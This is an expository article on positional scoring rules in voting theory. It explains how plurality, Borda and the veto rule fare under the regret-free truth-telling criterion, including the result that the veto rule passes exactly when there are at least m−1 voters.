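# Positional scoring rules and manipulation by a single voter: how the answer depends on the numbers of voters and alternatives

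## Scoring rules, ties and what it means to regret an honest vote

Under a positional scoring rule, every voter ranks all the alternatives, each alternative earns points according to its place on each ballot, and the alternative with the most points wins. Plurality voting is one such rule, in which only first place earns a point. Another is the Borda count, in which each step up the ballot is worth one more point. Social choice theorists have long studied whether a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. With at least three alternatives and three voters, every scoring rule sometimes allows this if the voter knows all the other ballots. If the voter knows only who won, some scoring rules never give them reason to regret an honest vote. Which rules these are depends on the number of voters relative to the number of alternatives, how many places on the ballot earn less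 than full points, and how ties are treated.

### Points and places

Let $n$ voters choose among $m$ alternatives. Each voter strictly ranks them all, and a profile is the list of everyone's rankings. A scoring rule has a score vector $(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m)$, written here from the top of the ballot to the bottom, with $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_m$ and $s_1 > s_m$. An alternative gets $s_j$ points from each voter who ranks it in place $j$.

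| Rule | Scores from top to bottom | $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $1, 0, \dots, 0$ | $m-1$ |
| Borda | $m-1, m-2, \dots, 0$ | $m-1$ |
| Dowdall | $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac1m$ | $m-1$ |
| $k$-approval | $1$ for the top $k$ places, then $0$ | $m-k$ |
| Veto | $1, 1, \dots, 1, 0$ | $1$ |

The veto rule is also called negative plurality or antiplurality. It elects the alternative that the fewest voters rank last, so each ballot is in effect a vote against one alternative. It is $k$-approval with $k = m-1$, just as plurality is $k$-approval with $k = 1$.

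These rules can elect different alternatives from the same ballots. Suppose ten voters rank three alternatives: two voters rank them a, b, c; three rank them a, c, b; four rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Plurality elects a, with five first places to four for b and one for c. Borda elects b, with 11 points to 10 for a and 9 for c. The veto rule elects c, which only two voters rank last.

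Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Adding the same number to every score changes every total by the same amount, and multiplying all scores by a positive number does not change the order of the totals. With three alternatives, any score vector is therefore equivalent to $(1, t, 0)$, where $t$ is 0 for plurality, ¼ for Dowdall, ½ for Borda and 1 for veto.

The last column of the table gives $k^*$, a much cruder summary of a score vector. It counts the places at the bottom of the ballot that receive less than the top score, so that $s_1 = \dots = s_{m-k^*} > s_{m-k^*+1}$, but ignores how much less they receive. Plurality, Dowdall and Borda give second place very different scores, yet all three have $k^* = m-1$ because only first place receives full points. A rule that gives full points to the top three of five alternatives has $k^* = 2$, whatever lower scores it gives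 the other two. Many of the results below depend on $k^*$.

### Why ties need a convention

Alternatives can have equal totals, so an election for one post needs a way to break ties. In general, no way of breaking ties treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) contains a short proof. Suppose there are two voters and two alternatives, one voter ranks 1 over 2, the other ranks 2 over 1, and the rule elects 1. If the names of the alternatives are swapped, a rule that treats alternatives alike must elect 2. But the swap only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so a rule that treats voters alike must still elect 1.

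The clash does not arise for every $n$ and $m$. Hervé Moulin proved that a single-winner rule that treats all voters and all alternatives alike exists if and only if $m$ cannot be written as a sum of divisors of $n$ greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a newer proof. No such rule exists for six voters and five alternatives, since 5 = 2 + 3. One does exist for five voters and three alternatives, but scoring totals can still tie. If first places split 2, 2 and 1, for example, plurality has two leaders, and an even-handed tie-break would have to use something in the profile other than the points.

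Tie-breaking rules usually give up equal treatment of either the alternatives or the voters. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022) study both kinds in *Regret-Free Truth-Telling Voting Rules*. Fixed-order tie-breaking chooses the tied alternative that comes first in an order set in advance. All voters still count equally, so such rules are called anonymous, but the alternative at the head of the order has an advantage. Voter tie-breaking chooses the tied alternative that one designated voter ranks highest. All alternatives are then treated equally, so such rules are called neutral, but the designated voter has some extra power.

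A third option is to leave the tie unbroken and treat the set of leaders as the outcome, as Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) do in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*. This requires specifying when a voter prefers one set to another. They use a cautious criterion due to Jerry Kelly, under which a set is better than a different one only if each of its members is at least as good as each member of the other. Many pairs of sets are not comparable under this criterion, whereas the voter's ranking is enough to compare any two single winners.

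### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and large electorates

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, with at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof rules with a single winner are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's first choice always wins. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any strict ranking and that every alternative wins in some profile.

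The theorem applies to scoring rules, with two small qualifications. First, it requires that every alternative can win, and some scoring rules fail this condition. With two voters and four alternatives, a fixed-order veto rule never elects the last alternative in the order, because at least two alternatives escape both vetoes. But under a strategy-proof rule, a voter cannot change the winner by switching between two ballots that rank the possible winners in the same order, since otherwise a voter whose true ranking was one of them would gain by submitting the other. The theorem therefore still applies to the alternatives that can win, provided there are at least three, as there always are under a scoring rule with two or more voters. Second, plurality with two voters and voter tie-breaking is an exception because it is a dictatorship, in which the designated voter settles every disagreement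 in her own favour. With three or more voters, no scoring rule is dictatorial.

The theorem places no condition on the number of voters. One profile in which a voter gains by lying is enough to defeat strategy-proofness, and such profiles exist at every size, even though any given ballot is less likely to matter in a large electorate. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, construct one for every $n \ge 4$ and every scoring rule with $s_1 > s_2$. For even $n$, one voter's ranking begins c, a, b. Among the others, $(n-2)/2$ voters begin with a and then b, the same number begin with b and then a, and one last voter begins b, c, a. The two equal blocks cancel, so b leads a by exactly $s_1 - s_2$. If the first voter moves a to first place on her ballot, a gains exactly $s_1 - s_2$ and ties with b. When a precedes b in the fixed tie-breaking order, a wins,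 and she prefers a to b. Adding one voter to each block does not change this calculation, so it holds for every even $n \ge 4$.

For the veto rule, where $s_1 = s_2$, the example is even simpler. Suppose there are three alternatives, with ties broken in the order a, b, c. One voter ranks b first, a second and c last, and everybody else also puts c last. If she votes honestly, neither a nor b is vetoed, and a wins the tie. If she puts a last instead, b is the only alternative without a veto and wins. Again, the number of other voters doesn't matter.

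### The regret test

That last voter gains by lying if she knows how everybody else voted. After most elections, she knows only the rule, her own ranking and the winner. From these she can work out which combinations of other ballots would have produced this winner alongside her honest vote.

Suppose a has won and she wonders whether she should have put a last. If everybody else put c last, the lie would have elected b, her favourite. But a would also have won if everybody else had put b last, and then the lie would have given a one veto and c none, electing c, her least preferred alternative. Nothing she has seen rules this out, so she cannot conclude that lying would have been better.

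A voting rule is regret-free if this holds generally. Write $f(P)$ for the winner at profile $P$, $P_i$ for voter $i$'s true ranking, $P_{-i}$ for the ballots of all the others, and $x \succ_i y$ when voter $i$ truly prefers $x$ to $y$. Arribillaga and colleagues define the rule $f$ as regret-free if, for every voter $i$, every profile $P$ and every false ballot $P_i'$ with

$$f(P_i', P_{-i}) \succ_i f(P),$$

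there are other ballots $P^*_{-i}$ for which

$$f(P_i, P^*_{-i}) = f(P) \quad\text{and}\quad f(P_i, P^*_{-i}) \succ_i f(P_i', P^*_{-i}).$$

The first line describes a lie that would have helped. The second requires that the same lie would have hurt in some profile consistent with the same winner. That profile may differ from lie to lie. A rule therefore fails the condition only if some lie helps in at least one profile consistent with the winner and hurts in none of them. Every strategy-proof rule is regret-free, because no lie helps under such a rule.

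The test ignores probabilities, which makes it lenient in one way and strict in another. A lie does not count against a rule if it would hurt the voter in even one profile, however unlikely the voter thinks that profile is. But a rule fails if even one voter with one particular ranking would regret an honest vote after seeing one improbable winner.

If an honest voter's last choice wins, no lie could have given her a worse result, so the second line of the definition cannot be satisfied. Under a regret-free rule, therefore, no other ballot of hers could have prevented that win. The veto rule meets this condition because her honest ballot already counts against her last choice as heavily as any ballot can.

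### Where the test comes from

The idea reached voting theory by two routes, one through computer science and one through the theory of matching markets.

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, replaced the fully informed manipulator with one who knows only that the other ballots form one of a set of possible combinations, called an information set. A false vote is a dominating manipulation if it gives at least as good a winner as the true vote for every combination in the set, and a better winner for at least one. If the voter knows all the other ballots, the set has one member and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. They proved that for a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots, the Borda rule offers no dominating manipulation, and that no scoring rule does when there are at least $6(m-2)$ other voters.

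They also considered a voter who knows the current winner, and remarked that plurality is immune to manipulation in that case. Their current winner is the alternative that leads before the manipulator has voted, whereas the regret test includes her vote, and this difference reverses the result for plurality. Suppose a voter ranks c first, b second and a last, and hears that a leads among the other voters. Her honest vote is defensible, because c may be just one vote short, and deserting c for b could then be a mistake. Now suppose she learns instead that a has won with her vote for c included. Then her vote for c achieved nothing, while a vote for b might have elected b and could not have given her a worse result.

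In Reijngoud and Endriss's model, a pollster collects a ballot from every voter and publishes a summary, which can range from the complete profile to nothing. A voter who answered the poll truthfully then considers changing her ballot in the real election, assuming that nobody else will change theirs. Her information set contains every combination of other ballots that, together with her own, would have produced the published summary. When the summary is only the winner's name, the condition for an incentive to lie is the same as in the regret test, namely that lying gives her a better outcome in some possible case and a worse one in none. Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues call such a manipulation safe in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*.

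The word regret came from a chapter of the economist Marcelo Ariel Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Market Design* (2018). Fernandez was trying to explain why deferred acceptance, the procedure that assigns new doctors to American hospitals, works well even though participants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In his example, hospitals make offers in order of preference, and each doctor holds on to the best offer so far. Dr. Bob prefers Johns Hopkins to Mount Sinai. Depending on the other participants' preferences, listing only Johns Hopkins can get him a job there when an honest list would have got him Mount Sinai. But if Johns Hopkins does not want him, the short list leaves him without a job. He then knows that an honest list could not have done worse and might have got him Mount Sinai, so he regrets the lie.

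Fernandez proved that under deferred acceptance neither doctors nor hospitals ever have this kind of regret about reporting honestly, and that no other procedure in a natural class of stable matching procedures has this property. Chen and Möller (2024), in *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent*, extended the approach to assigning pupils to schools. Arribillaga and colleagues, including Fernandez, applied it to voting and noted that it is equivalent to the poll model with winner information. The voter makes the same comparison over the same set of possible ballots in both cases, although the poll comes before the election and regret comes after it.

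Fernandez motivates the notion with psychological evidence that people anticipate regret and act to avoid it, more so when they expect to learn what they missed. He acknowledges that the definition leaves out other findings, such as that regret comes in degrees and that people regret harmful actions more than missed opportunities. For voting, the notion need not rely much on the psychology, because a risk-averse voter who has heard only the winner's name is in the same position whether or not she is prone to regret.

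### Rules that depend only on first choices

Regret-freeness is weaker than strategy-proofness in general, but Arribillaga and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent for rules in which the winner depends only on the voters' first choices. The key case in the proof is a voter whose last choice has won.

Suppose such a rule is not strategy-proof. Then at some profile the winner is w, and a voter with ranking $P_i$ could have obtained a winner she prefers, say y, by submitting $P_i'$. Her first choice cannot be w, since she prefers y. Now suppose she is replaced by a voter with the same first choice who ranks w last. The rule depends only on first choices, so it still elects w when the new voter votes honestly and y when she submits $P_i'$. Because w is her last choice, she prefers y, and in every other profile consistent with a victory for w, the lie gives her either w or something better.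 She therefore regrets her honest vote, so the rule is not regret-free.

The voter who regrets voting honestly need not be the one the argument started with. If the original voter ranked some alternatives below w, lying might have given her an outcome worse than w. The argument therefore depends on voters being able to rank w last, which is why the result requires that voters may hold any strict ranking.

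Together with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this implies that when there are three or more alternatives and each can win, a rule based only on first choices is regret-free if and only if it is a dictatorship. Among scoring rules, the result covers plurality with fixed-order tie-breaking. It does not in general cover plurality with voter tie-breaking, because the designated voter's lower places can matter. For example, if her first choice is a and the other four voters split evenly between b and c, her ranking of b and c decides the winner.

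Yoshimura (2026) points out in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* that the regret test cannot rank the non-strategy-proof rules in this class, because they all fail it. Yoshimura instead grades them by how many other ballots a voter must see before some lie carries no risk. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) introduces a test that considers only the cases in which an honest vote leads to its worst possible outcome.

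With only two alternatives the difficulty disappears. A ranking of two alternatives is just a first choice, so every rule belongs to the class and the two tests coincide. Arribillaga and colleagues, building on a theorem of Moulin's, identify the rules that pass both. Each rule has a list of winning coalitions for one alternative, x, and enlarging a winning coalition always gives another winning coalition. Alternative x wins if its supporters form a coalition on the list, and otherwise the other alternative wins. Simple majority, a two-thirds requirement and a rule that gives some voters more weight than others all have this form. A supporter of x who lies only shrinks the coalition for x, which can never turn a defeat for x into a victory. All scoring rules reduce to simple majority here, because when $s_1 > s_2$ the alternative with more first places has more points.

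## Why plurality, Borda and every rule that favours first place fail

The argument from first choices shows that plurality with fixed-order tie-breaking fails, but it does not cover Borda or Dowdall, where every place on the ballot matters, or, in general, plurality with voter tie-breaking. Arribillaga and colleagues cover all these cases by proving that, with at least three voters and at least three alternatives, no scoring rule with $s_1 > s_2$ is regret-free, whether a fixed order or a designated voter's ranking breaks ties. The scoring rules with $s_1 > s_2$ are those with $k^* = m-1$.

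The size of the gap between the scores for first and second place makes no difference. With three alternatives, the scores (1, 0.999, 0) are almost those of the veto rule, but the rule still fails, as plurality does.

### A lie that cannot backfire

The proof uses a simple lie. Suppose w has won, and a voter's honest ballot has x in place $j$ and y immediately below it, both above w. If she swaps x and y, then y gains $s_j - s_{j+1}$ points, x loses the same number, and every other total stays the same.

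Before the swap, w beat every other alternative, either on points or on the tie-break. After the swap, w still beats all of them except perhaps y, since only y's total may have risen. So the new winner is either w or y, and she prefers y to w. The swap does not change how ties between w and any other alternative are broken, because a fixed order does not depend on the ballots and, even if she is the designated voter, her two ballots rank w the same way against every other alternative.

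This argument holds however the others voted. Once she has seen w win, she knows that the lie could not have hurt her, so she regrets her honest vote if the lie would have helped in even one profile.

Whether a voter can ever gain by swapping two adjacent choices on her ballot depends on the scores. If places $j$ and $j+1$ have the same score, swapping the alternatives in those places changes no totals. If $s_1 > s_2$, swapping her first and second choices always changes their totals, and the swap cannot hurt her when her sincere ballot would elect her third choice or a lower one.

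By the same reasoning, she can safely put all the alternatives above w in any order, not just swap neighbours. Since w and everything below it keep their points, nothing she likes less than w can overtake it. For example, a voter whose fifth choice has won could safely move her fourth choice to the top of the ballot.

Lying by ranking the winner lower can be risky for a voter who knows only who won, even under Borda, which is notorious for encouraging voters to bury a strong rival at the bottom of the ballot. Suppose three voters use Borda, with ties going to a. One voter honestly ranks b first, a second and c last, and a wins. She wonders whether she should have voted b, c, a.

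- If the other two voted a, c, b and b, a, c, then a and b tied on 4 points. Burying a would have cut its total to 3 and elected b, her favourite.
- If the other two voted c, a, b and a, c, b, then a won with 4 points to 3 for c. Burying a would have reversed those two totals and elected c, her last choice.

She cannot tell these cases apart, so she has no reason to regret leaving *a* in second place. Borda fails the regret test because of a milder lie, in which a voter gives up on her favourite to support a compromise. Plurality fails because of the same lie.

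### Three voters

One profile is enough to show the failure for every rule with $s_1 > s_2$ when there are three voters and three alternatives. The rankings, from top to bottom, are:

- first voter: a, c, b
- second voter: c, b, a
- third voter: b, a, c

Each alternative is ranked first once, second once and third once, so all three totals are $s_1 + s_2 + s_3$ whatever the scores are. Ties go to a, so a wins, and the second voter gets her last choice. If she reports b, c, a instead, b gains $s_1 - s_2$ and wins outright.

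| Rule | Each total after honest votes | a after the lie | b after the lie | c after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 1⅚ | 1⅚ | 2⅓ | 1⅓ |

If the second voter votes honestly under Borda, a wins in only six of the 36 ways the other two can fill in their ballots. In four of the six, both of the others put a first, and her lie would not change the winner. In the remaining two, one votes a, c, b and the other b, a, c, and her lie would elect b.

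Under plurality, a wins in 12 of the 36 combinations, and the lie would have elected b in eight of those. A voter who thought all combinations equally likely would therefore have more reason for regret under plurality than under Borda, but this difference does not affect the result of the test.

The example also works under voter tie-breaking. If the first voter is the designated one, her ranking breaks the three-way tie in favour of a, and after the lie there is no tie.

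Adding alternatives does not prevent the manipulation either. If everyone ranks the new ones below a, b and c, they cannot reach the leaders' scores, and the second voter's swap still moves $s_1 - s_2$ points.

### Why more voters do not help

For a larger odd number of voters, we can add pairs to these three, with one voter in each pair ranking a, b, c and the other b, a, c. A pair gives $s_1 + s_2$ points to each of a and b, but only $2s_3$ to c. So a and b remain level, c falls behind, and a wins on the tie-break. The second of the original three voters can still put b ahead by $s_1 - s_2$. Her ballot decides the election even with 1,000,001 voters, when there are 499,999 such pairs.

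For an even number of voters, we can use the slightly different profile from Reijngoud and Endriss that showed earlier that strategy-proofness fails. In that profile b wins, but a voter with the ranking c, a, b can create a tie between a and b by swapping her top two, and the fixed order breaks the tie in favour of a. Under voter tie-breaking, the designated voter can be any voter in the profile who ranks a above b. Since b is the manipulating voter's third choice, the swap could not have hurt her, so the profile shows that regret-freeness fails too.

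With an odd number of voters, the tie-break decides the honest outcome and the lie then breaks the tie, whereas with an even number the lie creates the tie that the tie-break decides. In both cases the deciding margin is one voter's $s_1 - s_2$, and the balanced pairs keep it the same for any number of voters.

Such close results become rare as the electorate grows. Basteck observes in *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* that a single voter is typically not pivotal when voters are numerous relative to alternatives. These rules still fail, because the swap carries no risk for a voter who sees her third choice win. She does not need to know whether the race was close, because if it was not, the lie makes no difference.

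Two voters are an exception, though. Suppose there are three alternatives and the scores are $(1, t, 0)$, with $t$ strictly between ½ and 1. Then a voter's last choice can never win. It gets at most one point, from the other voter's first place. The other voter's second place must then go either to the first voter's favourite, which scores $1 + t$, or to her second choice, which scores $2t$. Both totals exceed 1. The safe swap needs a winner that the voter ranks third, so it is never available.

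The only other way she can miss her first choice is if her second choice wins. Suppose she ranks x, y, z and y wins. The other voter may have voted y, z, x or z, y, x, and every false ballot that could make x win would elect z against one of those two ballots. These rules are therefore regret-free with two voters, even though first place scores more than second.

Borda, where $t$ is exactly ½, falls just outside the exception. If one voter ranks the alternatives c, b, a and the other ranks them a, b, c, all three tie. If a wins the tie, the first voter would have done better by ranking b first. With three voters, the exception disappears for the other values of $t$ too, because the three-voter profile above can be manipulated for every $t$ below 1.

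### The earlier result on polls

Reijngoud and Endriss proved most of this in 2012, in their poll model. Their theorem covers scoring rules with $s_1 > s_2$ and fixed-order tie-breaking, for at least three alternatives and at least four voters. The proof uses the same lie throughout. A voter whose third choice would win if she were honest swaps her top two, which makes her second choice win. They leave the reader to check that the lie is safe, which follows from the argument about neighbours above the winner.

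The result requires at least four voters because of the profile used for odd electorates. The voter who may lie ranks c, a, b. One other voter ranks c, b, a, another ranks b, a, c, and the rest divide equally between ballots that begin a, b and ballots that begin b, a. With five voters and the plurality rule, b and c have two first places each and a has one. Ties are broken in the order a, b, c, so b wins. If the voter who may lie moves a to the top, a and b have two first places each, and a wins.

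With three voters, the two balancing groups are empty, so c is first on two of the three ballots and gets $2s_1 + s_3$ points, against $s_1 + s_2 + s_3$ for b. So c wins, and since c is the voter's favourite, she has no regret. Arribillaga and colleagues close this gap and extend the result to voter tie-breaking, which the earlier theorem did not cover. Berzi and colleagues have a related result for rules with $s_1 > s_2$ that do not break ties.

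In the poll setting, the guarantee that the lie is safe covers only a single voter who changes her ballot while the others keep theirs. Suppose that in a plurality poll of seven voters, three vote for a, two have the ranking c, b, a and two have the ranking b, c, a. Any one of the last four could create a tie between her second choice and a by voting for that second choice. If all four do this, b and c exchange supporters and a still wins.

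### The price in efficiency

A rule is efficient if it never elects an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. Arribillaga and colleagues deduce from their theorem that no efficient scoring rule with fixed-order tie-breaking is regret-free when there are more than two voters.

An efficient scoring rule with fixed-order tie-breaking must give first place more points than second ($s_1 > s_2$), so the theorem applies to it. To see why, suppose first and second place earn the same, and let a come first in the tie-breaking order. If every voter ranks b first and a second, both alternatives receive $ns_1$ points, the most that any alternative can get. The tie then goes to a, although everybody prefers b.

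This example violates even unanimity, a much weaker requirement than efficiency, under which an alternative should win if every voter ranks it first. Reijngoud and Endriss note that a scoring rule satisfies unanimity exactly when $s_1 > s_2$, so the corollary also holds with unanimity in place of efficiency. With more than two voters, a fixed-order scoring rule can therefore pass the regret test only if it sometimes rejects an alternative that every voter ranks first.

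A rule can give first place more points than second and still be inefficient. Suppose four alternatives are scored 2, 1, 1, 0. Two voters rank them p, y, x, q and two rank them q, y, x, p, so every alternative gets 4 points. If x comes first in the fixed tie-breaking order, x wins, although all four voters prefer y. This rule is also not regret-free.

Voter tie-breaking removes the conflict. If everybody ranks y above x, then y has at least as many points as x, so x can lead only in a tie that includes y. The designated voter prefers y, so x loses. Every scoring rule is therefore efficient under this convention, including those with $s_1 = s_2$. A rule can thus avoid the theorem and remain efficient, but it no longer treats voters equally.

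## The veto rule and the threshold of m − 1 voters

With three or more voters, a scoring rule can be regret-free only if first and second place receive the same score. The veto rule extends this equality as far as possible, giving one point to every place except the last ($k^* = 1$). Arribillaga and colleagues proved that with $n$ voters, $m \ge 3$ alternatives and fixed-order tie-breaking, the veto rule is regret-free if and only if $n \ge m-1$.

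Most elections easily meet this condition. Two voters are enough for three alternatives, and a hundred voters are enough for as many as 101. The condition fails when a small group chooses from a long list, for example when a committee of five considers forty applicants.

### The only lie that can help

Each ballot in effect vetoes one alternative, so a lie matters only if it changes which one. Suppose a voter honestly vetoes her last choice, z, and w wins.

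If w is z itself, no lie helps her, because her honest ballot already counts against z as heavily as any ballot can.

Suppose w is not z, and she vetoes some third alternative x instead of z. Then x has one more veto, z has one fewer, and the other counts stay the same. Only z has gained on w, so the winner is now either w or z, and she is no better off. Any lie that helps her must therefore be a veto of w.

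If she vetoes w instead of z, an alternative she likes better than w may win. But z could also win, because she no longer vetoes it, and so could an alternative she ranks between w and z. If w is second to last on her ballot, only a win for z would leave her worse off.

### Two elections with three voters

Suppose there are five alternatives, with ties broken in the order a, b, c, d, z. One of the three voters ranks them c, d, b, a, z. She honestly vetoes z, and a wins.

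Three vetoes can cover at most three alternatives, so at least two receive none. The winner is the first of these in the tie-breaking order. This is never z, because another alternative without a veto always comes before it. She therefore vetoed an alternative that could not have won. She regrets her honest vote because vetoing a would have elected b, c or d, all of which she prefers to a.

With d removed, the order is a, b, c, z. Her ranking is c, b, a, z, and a has won again. Three vetoes are now enough to cover every alternative except z. If the other two voters vetoed b and c, her honest veto of z left a as the only alternative without a veto. Had she vetoed a instead, z would have been the only one, and her last choice would have won. She cannot rule out that the others voted this way, so she has no reason to regret vetoing z.

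In the first election, a wins whenever neither of the other two voters vetoes it, which leaves 16 possible pairs of vetoes. In the second election there are nine. The table shows who would have won in these cases if she had vetoed a.

| Winner if she vetoes a | Five alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| b | 9 | 4 |
| c | 5 | 3 |
| d | 2 | – |
| z | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 9 |

With five alternatives, the lie would have helped her in every case. With four, it would have helped in seven cases out of nine, and the rule passes the test because the lie would not have helped in the other two.

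### The proof for any number of voters

Suppose first that $n \ge m-1$, and that w has won after a voter vetoed her last choice, z. There are $m-2$ alternatives besides w and z, and at least $m-2$ voters besides her. So the others may have vetoed each of those alternatives at least once, and vetoed neither w nor z. Then w is the only alternative without a veto. If she moves her veto from z to w, z becomes the only alternative without a veto and wins.

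This works for any voter and any winner other than her last choice. The one lie that could help her could also have given her the worst possible result, so the rule is regret-free. Neither count has a tie, so this half of the proof holds under any tie-breaking rule.

Now suppose that $n \le m-2$. Let a be first in the tie-breaking order and z last. Consider a voter who ranks z last and a second to last, and suppose that a has won. With so few voters, at least two alternatives always receive no veto, so z cannot win. If she vetoes a, then a loses, because some other alternative has no veto. The new winner is neither a nor z, so she prefers it to a.

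The lie helps in every profile consistent with the winner, which gives the voter a stronger reason for regret than the test requires, since one such profile would be enough. Under plurality, by contrast, a voter who abandons her favourite for a compromise usually does not change the outcome.

### Why the threshold is m − 1

*Worst-case Strategy-proofness* contains a lemma with the same threshold. Under the veto rule with fixed-order tie-breaking, every alternative wins in some profile if and only if $n \ge m-1$. With at least $m-1$ voters, any alternative can win outright, because the voters can veto each of its rivals at least once. With fewer voters, the last alternative in the tie-breaking order never wins.

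The same argument shows exactly which alternatives can win when there are too few voters. Some alternative always receives no vetoes, so the winner must have none, and every alternative ahead of it in the order must have at least one. Since $n$ voters can veto at most $n$ different alternatives, only the first $n+1$ in the order can win.

In the committee of five with forty applicants, that means only six applicants can win, however the members vote. If a member thinks one of the other 34 is the worst of all and votes honestly, her veto has no effect. She may well regret that vote if the winner is the applicant she likes least among the six.

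The committee could solve this by taking the 34 names off the ballot. Five voters would then choose among six alternatives, which is at the threshold, so the rule would be regret-free. No applicant would lose a chance of winning, because the tie-breaking order had already eliminated the 34 from the longer ballot before anyone voted, though they might still object to that.

Arribillaga and colleagues assume throughout that every alternative can win in some profile, but under the fixed-order veto rule some alternative can never win when $n < m-1$. Taken strictly, their definition therefore excludes cases in which their theorem shows that the rule fails. Their proof does not use the assumption, though, and the regret test makes sense without it.

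### How much protection the threshold gives

At the threshold, only a rare coincidence makes the lie dangerous. Take the same kind of voter as before, who ranks z last and a second to last, with a first and z last in the tie-breaking order. Let $n = m-1$, and suppose that a has won. If she had vetoed a, z would have won only if the other $m-2$ voters had vetoed each of the remaining $m-2$ alternatives exactly once. They can do that in $(m-2)!$ ways. The combinations of vetoes consistent with a's victory number $(m-1)^{m-2}$, because each of the others may have vetoed anything except a. The share of cases in which the lie would have hurt her is therefore

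$$\frac{(m-2)!}{(m-1)^{m-2}}.$$

This share is 2/9 with four alternatives, as in the table, about 9% with five, and less than 0.1% with ten. In all the remaining cases, the lie would have given her something better than a. A voter who thought all these combinations equally likely would need to dislike z very strongly to be glad she voted honestly, but the rule still passes because the regret test does not use probabilities.

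The danger is greater when voters far outnumber alternatives. If a voter moves her veto from her last choice, z, to the winner, w, then z gains two vetoes relative to w, while every other alternative gains only one. The lie therefore helps her last choice more than it helps any alternative she likes better. With three alternatives and a large electorate in which every other voter is equally likely to veto any alternative, vetoing a winner she ranks second would hurt her about twice as often as it helped.

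With more alternatives, the opposite can be true, because several alternatives that she prefers might benefit. None of this makes the rule strategy-proof at any size, as the earlier example with three alternatives showed.

### An earlier bound, twice as high

Reijngoud and Endriss showed in 2012 that the veto rule with fixed-order tie-breaking gives a voter who knows only the winner no incentive to lie. Their theorem requires $n \ge 2m-2$, twice the later threshold of $m-1$. With five alternatives, it requires at least eight voters, but four are enough.

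The extra voters come from a case that the proof did not need. For every false veto, Reijngoud and Endriss construct a profile in which it would have elected the voter's last choice. When the false veto falls on the winner, their construction needs each of the $m-2$ remaining alternatives to have at least one veto from the other $n-1$ voters. This requires $n-1 \ge m-2$, or $n \ge m-1$, which is the sharp bound.

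The profile is harder to build when the false veto falls on a third alternative. The voter's last choice z then gains only one vote on the winner w, so the two must start almost level. If w comes before z in the tie-breaking order, for example, another voter must veto w, so that w and z have one veto each and w wins the tie. Every other alternative then needs at least two vetoes to keep it out of contention. This takes $2(m-2)$ voters besides the manipulator and the one who vetoes w, hence $n \ge 2m-2$.

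But vetoing a third alternative never helps the voter, as the argument above shows. The voter therefore cannot regret being truthful instead, and there is no need to find a profile in which this veto does harm. Dropping this case from the older proof leaves the bound $n \ge m-1$.

The older theorem gave only a sufficient condition. Arribillaga and colleagues independently proved that their condition is both sufficient and necessary. The bound $n \ge 2m-1$, which is close to the older one, is exact for a different test. That test, from *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, covers only the cases where an honest vote leads to its worst possible outcome.

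### A unanimous favourite can lose

The veto rule passes the regret test by ignoring everything on a ballot except last place, and with fixed-order tie-breaking this can produce a winner that nobody wants. Suppose three voters choose among four alternatives, with ties broken in the order a, b, c, d. Their rankings are:

- first voter: b, a, c, d
- second voter: b, a, d, c
- third voter: b, a, c, d

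Two voters veto d and one vetoes c. No one vetoes a or b, so they tie and a wins the tie-break, although all three voters rank b first.

Any of the three could have elected b by vetoing a, yet none of them regrets voting honestly. As far as the first voter knows, the other two may have vetoed b and c, and only her veto kept d from winning. The same reasoning applies to the others. They would have to compare ballots to discover that they all wanted b.

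As in the earlier example about efficiency, the number of voters makes no difference. The winner can also be ranked much lower than second. Suppose that there are ten alternatives, and that every voter ranks *a* ninth and the same alternative tenth. Nine alternatives then have no vetoes, and *a* wins the tie because it comes first in the order, although every voter prefers each of the other eight.

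Such outcomes require a tie between alternatives that no voter ranks last. If every voter prefers x to y, then nobody ranks x last, so x has no vetoes. For y to win, it must also have no vetoes and win the tie-break.

In a large and divided electorate, two alternatives are unlikely to both receive no vetoes. With four alternatives and 20 voters who each veto one at random, the probability is less than six in a million. But real voters don't veto at random, and a group that agrees on its least preferred alternative can easily produce such a tie. If all 20 voters veto the same alternative, the winner among the other three depends only on the tie-breaking order.

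Other $k$-approval rules share this problem with the veto rule. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, cite a result by Llamazares and Peña that plurality is the only $k$-approval rule that respects the Pareto principles, which concern cases where every voter prefers one alternative to another.

### Blocking and electing

The main argument for the veto rule is that it makes an alternative that many people rank last easy to keep out. Each of the $n$ voters casts one veto, so the $m$ alternatives receive $n/m$ vetoes on average. If more than $n/m$ voters veto x, some other alternative must have fewer than $n/m$ vetoes, so x cannot win. With four alternatives, any group larger than a quarter of the electorate can block its shared last choice.

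The same group may have almost no power to elect an alternative. Kondratev and Nesterov (*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, 2018) calculated how large a group must be to guarantee either result, whatever the other voters do. With four alternatives, the group's share of the electorate must exceed the following levels.

| Rule | To elect its shared first choice | To block its shared last choice |
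|---|---|---|
| Plurality | ½ | ¾ |
| Borda | ¾ | ½ |
| Veto | no share is enough | ¼ |

Plurality is poor at blocking an alternative that most voters oppose, because those voters can split their votes among the others. In the seven-voter poll described earlier, a wins with three first places although the other four voters all rank it last. The veto rule never elects an alternative that more than half the voters rank last.

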